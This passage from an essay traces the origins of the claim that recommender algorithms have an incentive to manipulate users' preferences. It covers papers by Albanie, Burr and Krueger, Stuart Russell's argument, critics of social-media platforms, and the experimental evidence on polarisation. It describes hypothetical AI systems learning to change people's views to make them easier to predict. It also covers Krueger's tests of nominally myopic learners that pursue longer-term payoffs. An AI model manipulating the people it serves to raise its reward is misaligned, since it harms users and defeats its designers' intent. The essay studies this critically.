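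Of their 66 references, six concern machines that surpass human intelligence, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which they credit with a detailed analysis of how such a machine might manipulate people. They cite it mainly for contrast, since the danger they describe can arise before superintelligence. Another five concern the effects of feeds. Pariser is the most prominent author in that group, but they cite him for the familiar complaint that personalisation narrows what people see. The work they call most closely related to theirs, by the Brussels systems theorist Francis Heylighen, belongs to neither group. He had written about "psychological parasites", stimuli that lead to addiction, and about technologies that steer people towards set goals.

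Albanie and colleagues cite the August 2016 Guardian report on political clickbait as an example of learning by trial and error. They remark that even a fairly simple algorithm with the website owners' goal could have learned the owners' strategy of mass-producing fake stories. They made this step from people to software themselves, so the news may have prompted them to write, but it can't have been the source of their model.

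In their acknowledgements, they thank Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, "whose talks inspired much of this work", but none of their 66 references is to anything by him. Anyone who only counted citations would have missed this influence, much as MacRoberts and MacRoberts would predict.

Hibbard, Armstrong and Russell are missing from the list, as are Lanier and Harris. Bostrom could have given the writers the general idea that a machine might manipulate people, but the mechanism is ordinary reinforcement learning, and two of the three were on a doctoral programme in autonomous machines. It is doubtful whether they count as AI safety writers, since they raise superintelligence only to set it aside. If they don't, people trained in machine learning with no strong tie to either group had applied the incentive claim to feeds by January 2017.

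### The Bristol model of persuasion

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, also start from a program whose reward depends on what a user does. Their main example is a recommender that earns a reward when someone clicks. For each action a that it could take in the present state s, it works out the expected utility

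EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′),

where s′ is a possible next state, P is its probability and U is its value to the program. Suppose a click is worth 1 and anything else 0. A careful article with a 6% chance of a click then scores 0.06 and a misleading headline with a 9% chance scores 0.09, so the program shows the headline. Burr and colleagues complain that technical writers often treat "maximising relevance for the user" and "maximising clicks" as the same goal.

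They distinguish several ways a program can get a user to click. It can coerce users, for example by making them sit through an advertisement before a video, or deceive them with clickbait. It can also trade with them by offering something they want, or nudge them by exploiting mental shortcuts such as the urge to do what friends are doing. None of these methods relies on changing users' preferences.

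Burr and colleagues discuss changes in the users themselves under a separate heading, "second-order effects", and treat them as side effects. Someone who enjoys a certain kind of video comes back for more, which teaches the recommender what to offer, and the loop may end in addiction. Burr and colleagues thus make the influence and payoff claims but stop short of the incentive claim, rather as Pariser did. Their formula helps explain why. It values an action by the state that comes next, so it leaves out the extra clicks from a changed user unless somebody includes them in U. This makes their software myopic, unlike that of Albanie and colleagues.

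Burr and colleagues mention another route. Companies improve their software by testing versions against each other, as Google did with 41 shades of blue for its links, and this process may "stumble" on a very effective trick and keep it. They don't say that the trick might be a way of changing people. Krueger and colleagues tested that possibility in simulation.

Burr and colleagues' paper drew more evenly on both groups than any other early paper. It cites Pariser and O'Neil, and it uses figures from Harris's campaign, Time Well Spent, showing that people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and that 64% of its users regretted their use. It also cites Bostrom and two papers that Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others on the "value alignment problem", the task of getting a machine to pursue what people actually value. Burr and colleagues adopt the term but doubt those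 papers' remedy, which is for the machine to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They argue that a program that learns from clicks may learn what people can't resist instead of what they want.

The access dates in the paper's reference list help to reconstruct the order of work. On 4 March 2017, a year before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, its writers opened an article on how Facebook "likes" helped Trump. Although the paper came out six months after the scandal, this suggests that it didn't begin as a response. Both alignment papers have an access date of 30 November 2017. Perhaps the writers added the AI safety material to an existing draft, but the evidence is thin, because an access date records a single visit and people often know a paper well before they look it up for a reference list.

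### Krueger and colleagues' experiments

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change a program causes in the data it later receives. For a news site, that data consists of users and their clicks. Suppose a site has 500 moderate readers and 500 extreme ones. If 400 of the moderates leave, the audience changes but nobody's preferences do, which statisticians call covariate shift. If those 400 instead stay and become extreme, their preferences have changed, which statisticians call concept shift. Krueger and colleagues don't consider every auto-induced shift harmful. For example, a collision warning device changes its own data whenever the driver brakes in time.

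They built simple "unit tests" to find out which programs exploit these shifts. One was the guessing game with two random numbers. Another adapted the prisoner's dilemma so that the program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the program half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers its score in the next round by one point. Over ten rounds, starting after a cooperative move, a program that always cooperates scores 0 and one that always defects scores 0.5 − (9 × 0.5) = −4.

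A myopic program should defect every time. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as failing the test, because a program that cooperates takes a loss now for a better position later, like the news app that shows outrage at a loss for 20 displays. Ordinary myopic programs passed, but programs inside an outer loop often failed, especially when the population was large and the loop frequently replaced the worst programs.

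The outer loop caused failures even when it scored programs on a single round, which seems odd, because a single round always favours defecting. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation between a program's successive moves. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its score includes the benefit of that earlier move.

The same correlation can mislead a program that has no outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. A program that usually repeats its last action mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5, so cooperation can look like the better choice. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning program that gave no weight to the future settled into cooperating most of the time. The researchers had started it with a cooperative move and a low estimate for defecting,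 and without a start like that it always learned to defect. Still, setting the discount factor γ to zero doesn't guarantee a myopic recommender.

Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with more loyal types arriving more often. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts what the user will click on and puts one type of article at the top. The user type's loyalty then goes up by 0.03 times its interest in that type of article, and that interest goes up by 0.003. The simulation then rescales the user type's interests to keep their overall size fixed, so its interest in other types of article falls a little.

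They ran 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without. Each trial trained 20 recommenders, and every ten steps the loop replaced the four least accurate with copies of the four most accurate. With the loop, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same accuracy, recommenders in the outer loop caused more change than those without it if they predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, and less change below that. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its users.

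Krueger and colleagues stress that the users' interests drift by design. Even an ordinary recommender increases interest in whatever it puts at the top, so the experiment tests only whether the outer loop adds to the drift. The result also depended on an even mix of users at the start and on loyalty changing faster than interests. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left on the site. Because the audience changed so quickly, it is hard to tell how much the outer loop would have gained from shifting tastes alone.

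Their remedy, "context swapping", moves each program to a different copy of the simulation at every step, so if one program sacrifices clicks to change its users, another gets the benefit. This mostly worked in the unit tests but failed on the news site. Albanie and colleagues had suggested a "partial firewall" to limit what a feed learns about its users' responses, which has much the same purpose. The similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone who sees the feedback as the problem will think of cutting it off.

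### Where their references fall

Krueger and colleagues' references divide neatly by claim. On incentives, they cite AI safety work: Bostrom, Armstrong, Tom Everitt, and Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. On feeds and their social effects, they cite Pariser, Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a November 2016 Wired article about echo chambers and democracy, and studies of fake news during the election. We would expect this pattern if they took the incentive claim from AI safety and the facts about platforms from critics and the news.

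Krueger and colleagues support the influence claim with a finding from psychology that seeing a false story even once makes people more likely to believe it. They add that it "presumably" also makes people more interested in such stories. As with the television experiment in Pariser's book, a finding about belief is used as evidence about interest. They are careful about the platform claim, and deny that hidden incentives are mostly to blame for fake news or filter bubbles.

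Krueger and colleagues also cite a 2018 technical paper in which Virag Shah and colleagues noticed that a system can do better by attracting more of the users it already serves well. They call it the closest to their own work among papers of its kind. Part of the payoff claim had therefore reached them from engineers who wanted to exploit the effect.

Krueger and colleagues don't cite Albanie and colleagues, although they write that nobody had yet identified the problem of hidden incentives for such shifts. That may be right in a narrow sense, because Albanie and colleagues had imagined a feed that openly plans ahead, so its incentive to change people isn't hidden. Krueger and colleagues were concerned with software that is supposed to be short-sighted but isn't.

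It is more striking that Krueger and colleagues don't cite Hibbard. They write that a system trained on human feedback could improve its performance by altering people's preferences, "making them easier to satisfy". Hibbard argued almost exactly this in 2012, but the sentence has no reference. They may have thought of it themselves, or the idea may have become so familiar among AI safety researchers that nobody remembered where it came from. Their acknowledgements are consistent with the second explanation. They thank the AI safety teams at DeepMind and at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong had worked on related problems, for "lots of feedback", and Owain Evans for comments on drafts.

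### Dating the draft

The full paper by Krueger and colleagues doesn't cite Russell's *Human Compatible* either, although the book came out eleven months earlier. It does cite one paper that Russell co-wrote, so they knew some of his work. From the publication dates alone, one might suspect that the book gave them the idea of using a news feed as their example.

Earlier evidence rules this out. In their appendix on filter bubbles, they cite a Wikipedia article on confirmation bias, which their reference list shows they opened on 20 January 2019. The date alone isn't conclusive, because authors do copy entries from one bibliography to another. But *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, the May 2019 workshop version by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, already mentions in its abstract that the choice of content in content recommendation can change users'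 preferences or drive users away. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote that version.

Two summaries of the workshop paper omit the feed. Viktoriya Krakovna helped to organise the workshop, partly to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) counted the paper among the five of 35 accepted papers that dealt with long-term safety. Her example is a household robot that must predict whether its owner will want coffee, and wakes the owner early to make the prediction easier. The University of Cambridge (2019) used the same example in its notice for a reading group on 8 May, published under the paper's own title. A historian with only these summaries would wrongly conclude that the feed came later. However, the abstract describes just one simple test, so the simulated news site may well have been added later.

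A co-author later recalled that the work began in March or April 2018, around the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Chollet's thread and Tufekci's essay on YouTube. The news may therefore have led AI safety researchers to apply an old argument to feeds. But the project was about a side effect of training methods, and an example about coffee explained it just as well, so the researchers could have taken the example of feeds from the news without getting the problem itself from there.

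### What the three reference lists share

| Origin | Albanie and colleagues | Burr and colleagues | Krueger and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Bostrom | Bostrom, two papers co-written by Russell | Bostrom, Omohundro, Armstrong, Everitt, one paper co-written by Russell |
| Criticism of platforms | Pariser | Pariser, O'Neil, Time Well Spent | Pariser, Noble |
| News and election research | Guardian, August 2016 | Reports on Trump's campaign and Brexit | Wired, November 2016; studies of fake news |
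| Missing | Hibbard, Armstrong, Russell | Albanie and colleagues, Hibbard, Armstrong | Albanie and colleagues, Burr and colleagues, Hibbard, Russell's book |

Four works appear in all three lists: Pariser's *The Filter Bubble*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2015 study by Facebook researchers of how much opposing opinion people see, and the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. This overlap is weak evidence that any of the teams had read another's paper, because almost anyone would cite these works on their subjects. A shared reference to Heylighen's psychological parasites would have been much stronger evidence, but only Albanie and colleagues cite him.

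Shared mistakes don't connect the papers either. Neither Albanie and colleagues nor Krueger and colleagues repeat Pariser's slips about prime numbers and Netflix. Albanie and colleagues made their own mistake when they defined a policy as a function that gives a value to each combination of state and action, which textbooks call a value function. A policy is the rule that picks the action. Krueger and colleagues use the term correctly, but this doesn't prove that they hadn't seen the earlier paper, because careful readers would have corrected the slip.

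All three teams knew Pariser's book, the best known by the critics, and Bostrom's, the best known on AI risk, but none cited either of the other teams. This suggests that they applied the same argument to feeds separately, with the two books as common background, rather than taking it from one another. They were not strictly independent of the critics, since all three cite Pariser when they describe what feeds do.

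### Did the critics cite AI safety work?

The critics could also have borrowed from the safety writers, but the dates make this unlikely for the oldest critics. Lanier and Rushkoff wrote about agents in the 1990s. Pariser's book came out in 2011, a year before Hibbard's paper and three years before *Superintelligence*. Omohundro's paper already existed, but it is about what an AI would do to protect itself and its goals, so it wouldn't have helped Pariser with his example of gardening links.

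Critics writing in 2016 had more AI safety work to cite, but Harris, Zuboff and O'Neil blamed people and institutions. Their central arguments don't include the claim that the software itself has an incentive to manipulate users' preferences, so even a reference to Bostrom in one of these texts wouldn't show that its author had taken that claim from AI safety.

The lack of AI safety citations in these texts is also only weak evidence that the critics reached the idea independently. Most of their influential statements were newspaper essays, magazine columns or talks, which have no reference lists. Suppose a critic who had borrowed from AI safety would name an AI safety source in a newspaper essay 10% of the time, and one who hadn't would name one 1% of the time. If we start with a 50% chance that the critic borrowed, finding no such source lowers it to about 48%.

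The two clearest borrowings from AI safety both date from November 2017. Harris used the paperclip maximiser in his Stanford lecture without naming a text as its source, and at the end of the month Burr and colleagues looked up the two papers by Russell's group. Burr and his co-authors are as close to the critics as to AI safety, and they took from the papers a name and a formal statement for the gap between what people click on and what they want. Cristianini had already seen that gap in his own data. In 2012 he and two colleagues trained a program on data about which headlines attracted clicks at six news outlets, including the BBC. When they used it to rank 33 outlets by their appeal to BBC readers, the tabloids came out above the BBC.

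## Stuart Russell's version and where its facts came from

Russell (2019) raised the worry in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers published that October. One paragraph of the opening chapter presents it as a small present-day example of what happens when people give a machine the wrong objective. The paragraph makes all four claims and cites no evidence for any of them, so we have to trace his facts through his notes, his earlier talks and a comparison with the critics.

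### The argument step by step

Russell assumes that social media feeds are typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed shows. Predictable users bring in more money because a feed can more easily find something they will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm therefore learns to change users' minds, which in politics means making their views more extreme. He lists a resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

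A feed can get more clicks from a user whose preferences are easier to predict. For example, a hypothetical user wants exactly one of ten topics each day and will click on nothing else, and the feed can show her only one. If every topic is equally likely, the feed gets a click on 10% of days. If she wants cricket on 70% of days, the feed gets a click on 70% of days by always showing cricket. The feed gets more clicks in the second case because her topic is easier to predict, not because she wants to click more often.

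The argument so far gives a feed a reason to narrow people's interests. It becomes an argument about extremism only if extremists are easier to predict than moderates, and Russell gave no data for that premise. He saw part of the difficulty, allowing in a bracketed aside that there might be articles that die-hard centrists reliably click on, but he found it hard to imagine what they would be. When he later explained feeds in a World Economic Forum podcast, around the time of his BBC Reith Lectures in late 2021, he imagined a feed discovering that he liked cricket scores. Cricket is harmless, and a cricket fanatic is worth as much to such a feed as a political one.

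In the main text, Russell writes that the algorithm learns to change the user "like any rational entity". In a more careful endnote, he concedes that a simple program trained to predict clicks from past examples may not have this effect unless a company adds an outer loop of A/B testing, which means trying different versions on live users and keeping the one that does best. Krueger and colleagues tested this outer loop, and Russell's note came out between their workshop paper and their full paper.

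The same note also overstates the case against bandit algorithms. Russell writes that they, like reinforcement learning, "will have this effect" if they keep track of the user, even just as a history of clicks. A bandit algorithm tries different items and learns which ones bring the most reward. The standard kind counts only the immediate reward, so in the invented news app it would settle on mixed news. Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted program did sometimes act as if it were optimizing for later rounds, but only when they started it in a way that encouraged this.

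### The interview of December 2018

The earliest version found so far is in the *Stuart Russell* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) announced the interview on 9 December 2018 in *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview*. Russell brought up "what happened with Facebook" and click-through, then gave nearly the whole argument. He said that the way to maximise clicks is to modify people so that they become more predictable, and that one way to do that is to feed them information that pushes them towards extremes.

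What Russell told Fridman differs from the book in two ways. He said that users end up at "the nearest extreme or the nearest predictable point", which is better wording because a predictable interest, such as cricket, need not be extreme. He was also more cautious about the results. He thought there was a reasonable argument that feeds, among other things, were contributing to the destruction of democracy, while the book, ten months later, presented the damage as fact.

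Krueger and colleagues could have taken the example of a news feed from the interview, which came out six weeks before the first dated sign of the example in their references. The book came out too late for that. But their project was already months old when the interview appeared, so they may already have had the example, and Russell may have heard about their work from someone else. The dates therefore don't settle whether either borrowed from the other.

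His argument next appeared in Wired on 15 August 2019, two months before the book. CHAI's announcement, *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), credits the article to Nitzberg, the centre's executive director, and Olaf Groth, and doesn't mention Russell as an author. The article is probably not independent of Russell, though, because it shares with his earlier Fridman interview both the comparison to drug regulation, which two writers might think of separately, and a detail they are unlikely to have both added by chance. Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019) opens with caffeine-addled students who make a medicine in their dorm kitchen, and asks why software doesn't have to pass trials like those the US Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. In the interview, Russell had complained that no such agency stood between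 the human race and undergraduates "with too much caffeine".

Russell confirmed the connection in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He writes there that feeds will learn to manipulate people to make them more predictable, and his only reference for this is the Wired article, which he lists as the work of Groth, Nitzberg and Russell. That article is an opinion piece, and its text names no study. All three publications come from Russell's argument, although they seem to support one another.

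The Wired article includes a helpful diagnosis that the book leaves out. According to the article, the designers of feeds made the simple mistake of assuming that human tastes are fixed. If tastes were fixed, a program could maximise clicks only by finding out what people like.

### What Russell's notes reveal

Russell already had a general theory when he turned to feeds, which could serve as an example of it. In his notes, he credits the theory to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had watched a program learn to play draughts better than its creator. Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Russell had been thinking about the consequences of success in AI since at least 1995, when he and Peter Norvig ended their textbook with a section on the subject. By 2013 he believed that superhuman AI might be the most important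 question facing humanity.

Russell cites nobody for the feed argument itself, though he credits others freely in the very next note. There, on the idea that corporations are already runaway artificial agents, he cites a talk by the novelist Charles Stross, an article by the writer Ted Chiang and an essay by the computer scientist Danny Hillis. He also told Fridman that when he has an idea, he searches the literature to see whether someone else has had it or refuted it. The missing reference is therefore slightly better evidence than usual that he regarded the argument as his own. It isn't strong evidence, because his search evidently missed Hibbard, whose 2012 paper contains a closely related argument, and Albanie and colleagues, who had applied it to feeds in 2017.

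Russell had read some of the recommender critics. In the notes to his fourth chapter, on the misuse of AI, he recommends Zuboff's book and *Zucked*, by the early Facebook investor Roger McNamee, as recent works on surveillance and control. He also cites a February 2018 article by Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who warned of an "infopocalypse" in which people can no longer tell what is real. He can't have found the argument in Zuboff's or McNamee's book, because both came out in 2019, after the Fridman interview, though Zuboff had been publishing essays on the sale of predictions since 2016. He cites all three writers on what people do with technology, and covers what the algorithm learns in a different chapter.

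### Looking for shared mistakes

The references settle little about Russell's sources, so repeated errors could help trace them, but only if the errors are unusual. Two scribes could make the same common misspelling independently. Similarly, a doubtful claim that many newspapers were printing in 2018 can't show which of them Russell had read.

| Subject | What critics had claimed | Russell's version | How it stood in 2019 |
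|---|---|---|---|
| The feed's goal | Watch time or time on the site | Click-through | Too simple, since YouTube had switched from views to watch time in 2012 |
| Radicalisation | YouTube leads viewers to extremes | Feeds make users extreme | Doubtful, since audits had recorded recommendations but not changes in viewers |
| Why extremes pay | Extreme videos hold attention | Extreme people are predictable | Doubtful, as YouTube denied the first and nobody had shown the second |
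| Predictability | Companies or programs profit from predictable people | The algorithm makes people predictable | Plausible in theory, untested on real users |
| Planning | The feed thinks "20 steps ahead" | Feeds use reinforcement learning (in Wired) | True of some systems, over short periods |
| Politics | Feeds are damaging democracy | The same, with fascism and NATO added | Doubtful in so strong a form |

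The first row counts a little against direct copying, because Russell wrote "click-through", while Chaslot and most reporters on YouTube had written about watch time. Later press accounts, such as PBS's *Radical ideas spread through social media. Are the algorithms to blame?*, also wrote about watch time. Someone who had learned the subject from them would probably have used that term. "Click-through" comes from online advertising, where companies often pay by the click. Russell mentioned ads first when he explained the idea to Fridman, and his endnote on A/B testing refers to online marketing. But one critic, Tufekci, shared this emphasis and had put clicks on ads in the title of her 2017 talk. Russell also said in the World Economic Forum podcast that time on the platform was a slightly different measure but "basically the same thing".

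The claims about radicalisation and democracy do match, and both were doubtful, but they were also widely repeated. *How the internet may be turning us all into radicals*, in Maclean's, introduces Tufekci's talk with a line about algorithms that "have learned how to push our emotional buttons", so even the idea that the software had learned to do harm had appeared in the popular press. Russell's paragraph contains no figures that could identify a source, such as Chaslot's 15 billion recommendations of Alex Jones. He most likely took the platform claim from the news, as the critics' own readers did, and fitted it to a theory he already held.

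The source of Russell's point about predictability is harder to identify. Rushkoff and Zuboff had both written about predictability before him, but the word is so common that his using it doesn't show he took the idea from them. The claim that extremists are more predictable than moderates seems to be Russell's own, since none of the critics' texts discussed earlier contains it. It was also unsupported when he wrote it, so a later author who uses it to explain why feeds radicalise people has very probably read Russell, or someone who had.

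### Writers who took the worry from Russell

The test is unnecessary for Ashton and Franklin (2022), two researchers at University College London, because they name their source. The conference slides for their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, open with a page headed "Genesis of Paper" that consists mainly of Russell's sentence about the algorithm learning to modify the user's mind. Ashton and Franklin date his book to 2020, the year of the Penguin paperback. They also attribute his three principles for beneficial machines to "Russell (2000)", although he set them out in *Human Compatible*. Any other paper that credits those principles to Russell in 2000 probably took the reference from Ashton and Franklin.

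Ashton and Franklin, however, begin their explanation with popularity bias rather than copying Russell's mechanism. A recommender shows popular items more often, which makes them more popular, so it pushes everyone towards the same small set. People also tend to like what they see repeatedly. Together these effects make users more alike and easier to predict, which benefits the company even if nobody planned it. Ashton and Franklin also cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's answers to an opinion survey, and many participants then adjusted their views to fit the altered answers. This is evidence that people's preferences can be influenced. In their slides, they ask whether a system would have an incentive to change preferences on purpose, which Russell treated as settled.

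Ashton and Franklin list the papers by Krueger and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Evans as related research. So by 2022 they could have found the incentive claim in several places, and the slides show only that Russell's sentence prompted their work. Russell may also have influenced their choice of remedy. Their other 2022 paper argues that solutions require knowledge of "meta-preferences", a word Russell was using by January 2020 for people's preferences about how their preferences may change. Philosophers and economists had used the word long before Russell did.

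Journalists joined Russell's theory to the critics' facts. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) introduces his work through YouTube, which Russell's own paragraph doesn't mention. It repeats Tufekci's examples of jogging videos leading to ultramarathon videos and credits them to "one researcher". Later it says that the YouTube algorithm amplified people's worst impulses and so made them easier to satisfy. The article presents Tufekci's observations and Russell's explanation as a single story, with no sign that they came from different people and rested on different evidence.

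### A challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum

zdgroff (2021) publicly asked for that evidence in April of that year, in a post titled *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers are concerned about AI risk. zdgroff accepted the incentive claim for any sufficiently sophisticated system but doubted that existing systems were capable of changing preferences. Changing people is difficult, zdgroff argued, so any gain from doing it would be hidden by random noise and by the larger gain from showing people what they already like.

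Whether that is right depends on how long a change lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recommending an item raises a person's click rate from 10% to 10.01% for the next 1,000 displays, adding 0.1 clicks. If recommending it instead of today's favourite loses only 0.02 clicks, a long-horizon recommender should recommend it. Noise is a more serious obstacle. The number of clicks in 1,000 displays typically varies by nine or ten, so to detect a difference of 0.1 with reasonable confidence, a company would need to compare about 72,000 people who saw the item with 72,000 who didn't. A platform with a billion users can run thousands of these comparisons, but not one for each of billions of items, so it could probably learn only which broad kinds of content change people profitably.

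A commenter called reallyeli offered the simplest rival explanation, which is that people click on extreme political content, so a program that maximises clicks shows them more of it, and they become more extreme as a result. This is the accidental kind of preference shift, and it predicts everything Chaslot and Tufekci had observed. Neither zdgroff nor anyone else in the thread could say why Russell had preferred his own account.

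Sam Clarke replied that it didn't matter whether a program meant to radicalise anyone, since training selects whatever version scores best. reallyeli then dropped the word "intentionally" and asked whether training would still pick a program that shows so much extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks immediately. If that is right, the incentive to change people may exist but adds nothing to the explanation of why programs show so much of it.

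The closest thing to new evidence came from a commenter, Flodorner, who pointed out that Facebook had used deep reinforcement learning to manage notifications. Gauci, Conti and colleagues had described the system in *Horizon* (2018). It decides whether to send or drop each possible notification, with rewards for later activity and a penalty for each one sent. Flodorner argued that such a program has at least a theoretical incentive to change users if the information it receives reflects their preferences, and became noticeably more worried. But the paper didn't show that planning ahead was necessary, and a bandit algorithm that considered only immediate rewards might have done as well. Even if the program trained people to check their phones more often, that habit would be far from a change in their politics.

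YouTube was a stronger example that nobody in the thread mentioned. In December 2018, the month of the Fridman interview, Chen, Beutel and colleagues described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* a reinforcement learning recommender that Google had tested on YouTube's live traffic. The Wired article was right that some feeds used reinforcement learning. The YouTube recommender's reward included later viewing, but only over a matter of hours. Such a program could learn to start a binge, but it would get little reward for a conversion that took months.

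In the thread, the two groups' versions had already blurred. One commenter recalled that Tristan Harris had made Russell's claim too, then wondered whether Harris had only said that YouTube's algorithm sends people down rabbit holes. Ozzie Gooen thought the claim was less novel than Russell suggested, because partisan news channels had been changing people's preferences for years, and a recommender that sends people to such channels will change them too. His argument relies only on the influence claim, and a critic of television could have made it.

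### What experiments have found since

The existing evidence concerns what feeds show people and whether it changes their attitudes. For YouTube, it gives little support to the claim that recommendations radicalise viewers. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most views of these channels came from a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, often through subscriptions or links from other sites. Non-subscribers rarely got recommendations for such videos and even more rarely clicked on them.

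Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of viewers' own choices. They gave bots the viewing histories of real people. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest when the person had watched a lot of it. Neither study can refute criticism of YouTube as it was from 2016 to 2018, though. The company announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so later researchers were examining a different system from the one Chaslot and Tufekci had criticised.

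The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change. In a companion study of 23,377 Facebook users, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut material from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

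These results are evidence against large effects over a few months. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, partly because everyone in the experiments had already spent years with the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook was using emergency measures against misinformation for part of the period, which may have made its standard feed look better than it normally was.

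More recent experiments have found small effects in some conditions and almost none in others. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and gave nearly 9,000 people either slanted or balanced recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). The recommendations changed what people watched but barely affected their views on policy. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment with X's own algorithm also found only a small shift in policy opinions.

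A feed can therefore change political attitudes a little within days or weeks, which supports the influence claim. An effect of two points in a hundred is far smaller than the resurgence of fascism. It could matter across a whole electorate if it lasted and accumulated, but nobody has shown that it does.

None of these experiments tests whether a feed learns to change people because it gains from the change. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, the researchers chose which posts to move. In the Facebook study, the algorithm did hold people's attention for longer, but it could have done that by showing them what they already liked. Both studies published results on attitudes and activity. Checking Russell's mechanism would also require measuring whether people become more predictable after using a feed. zdgroff proposed doing this by putting users and non-users of a recommender into the same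 environment afterwards, which would test the payoff claim. To test the incentive claim, reallyeli suggested offering a recommender a choice between an item that gets more clicks now and one that gets fewer but polarises those who click on it. A program that learned to choose the second item, and stopped choosing it when polarised users became no more profitable than others, would be doing what Russell described.

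Only the platforms could run that experiment on real feeds, and Russell has come to accept how much evidence is missing. He told the World Economic Forum podcast that the companies kept the facts hidden and that the available evidence was suggestive but "not conclusive". He went on to say that algorithms had learned to manipulate people, at least according to mathematical models he and his colleagues had built. He also co-wrote Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper, which relied on simulated users.

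## Personal contacts and shared institutions

Russell credits nobody for his argument about feeds, and Krueger and colleagues give no reference for their sentence about making people easier to satisfy. Either could have picked up the idea in conversation. To judge how likely that is, a historian can list the people who might have told them, date each contact, and exclude any that came after their own first known statement of the worry or before the other person had the idea.

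The most important statements are the earliest ones that apply the incentive claim, or something close to it, to feeds. Albanie and colleagues made one in January 2017, Tristan Harris in November 2017, François Chollet in March 2018 and Russell in December 2018. Krueger and colleagues began their project in the spring of 2018 and were using feeds as an example by May 2019.

| Date | Contact | Whose first statement came later |
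|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tristan Harris's slides spread inside Google | Everyone's |
| 2015 | Nick Bostrom and a former head of YouTube attend the same dinner | Everyone's |
| About 2015 | Tristan Harris attends an Effective Altruism Global conference | Everyone's |
| January 2017 | Sam Harris shares a panel with Russell and Bostrom | Everyone's except Albanie and colleagues' |
| April 2017 | Sam Harris interviews Tristan Harris | Everyone's except Albanie and colleagues' |
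| April 2017 | Russell and Tristan Harris both speak at TED | Everyone's except Albanie and colleagues' |
| By July 2019 | Two effective altruists quote Tristan Harris's organisation | Nobody's |
| December 2020 | Tristan Harris appears on an effective altruist podcast | Nobody's |

A search for personal contacts between the two groups is almost bound to find some. If each group had 20 prominent people, there would be 400 possible pairs. If each pair had a 1% chance of leaving a record of a meeting, the chance of finding at least one record would be about 98%, even if no idea ever passed between the groups. A record of a meeting therefore matters less than what the two people could have learned from each other.

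### Harris among the effective altruists

Tristan Harris described the most informative contact in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He said he had gone to an Effective Altruism Global conference "in like 2015". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them see advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers. He remembered being frustrated that they worried about a "virtual risk called AI" when, in his view, social media was already a runaway AI.

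He didn't say which conference it was. The most likely one is the conference at Google's campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August 2015, because he comes from the area and had worked for Google. Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) fits his complaint. It describes a movement turning from poverty to AI, and says that several people there called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, which replies to the Vox article, adds that staff from the AI risk organisations were easy to approach there. If he attended this conference, he could have talked to AI safety researchers two years before his Stanford lecture.

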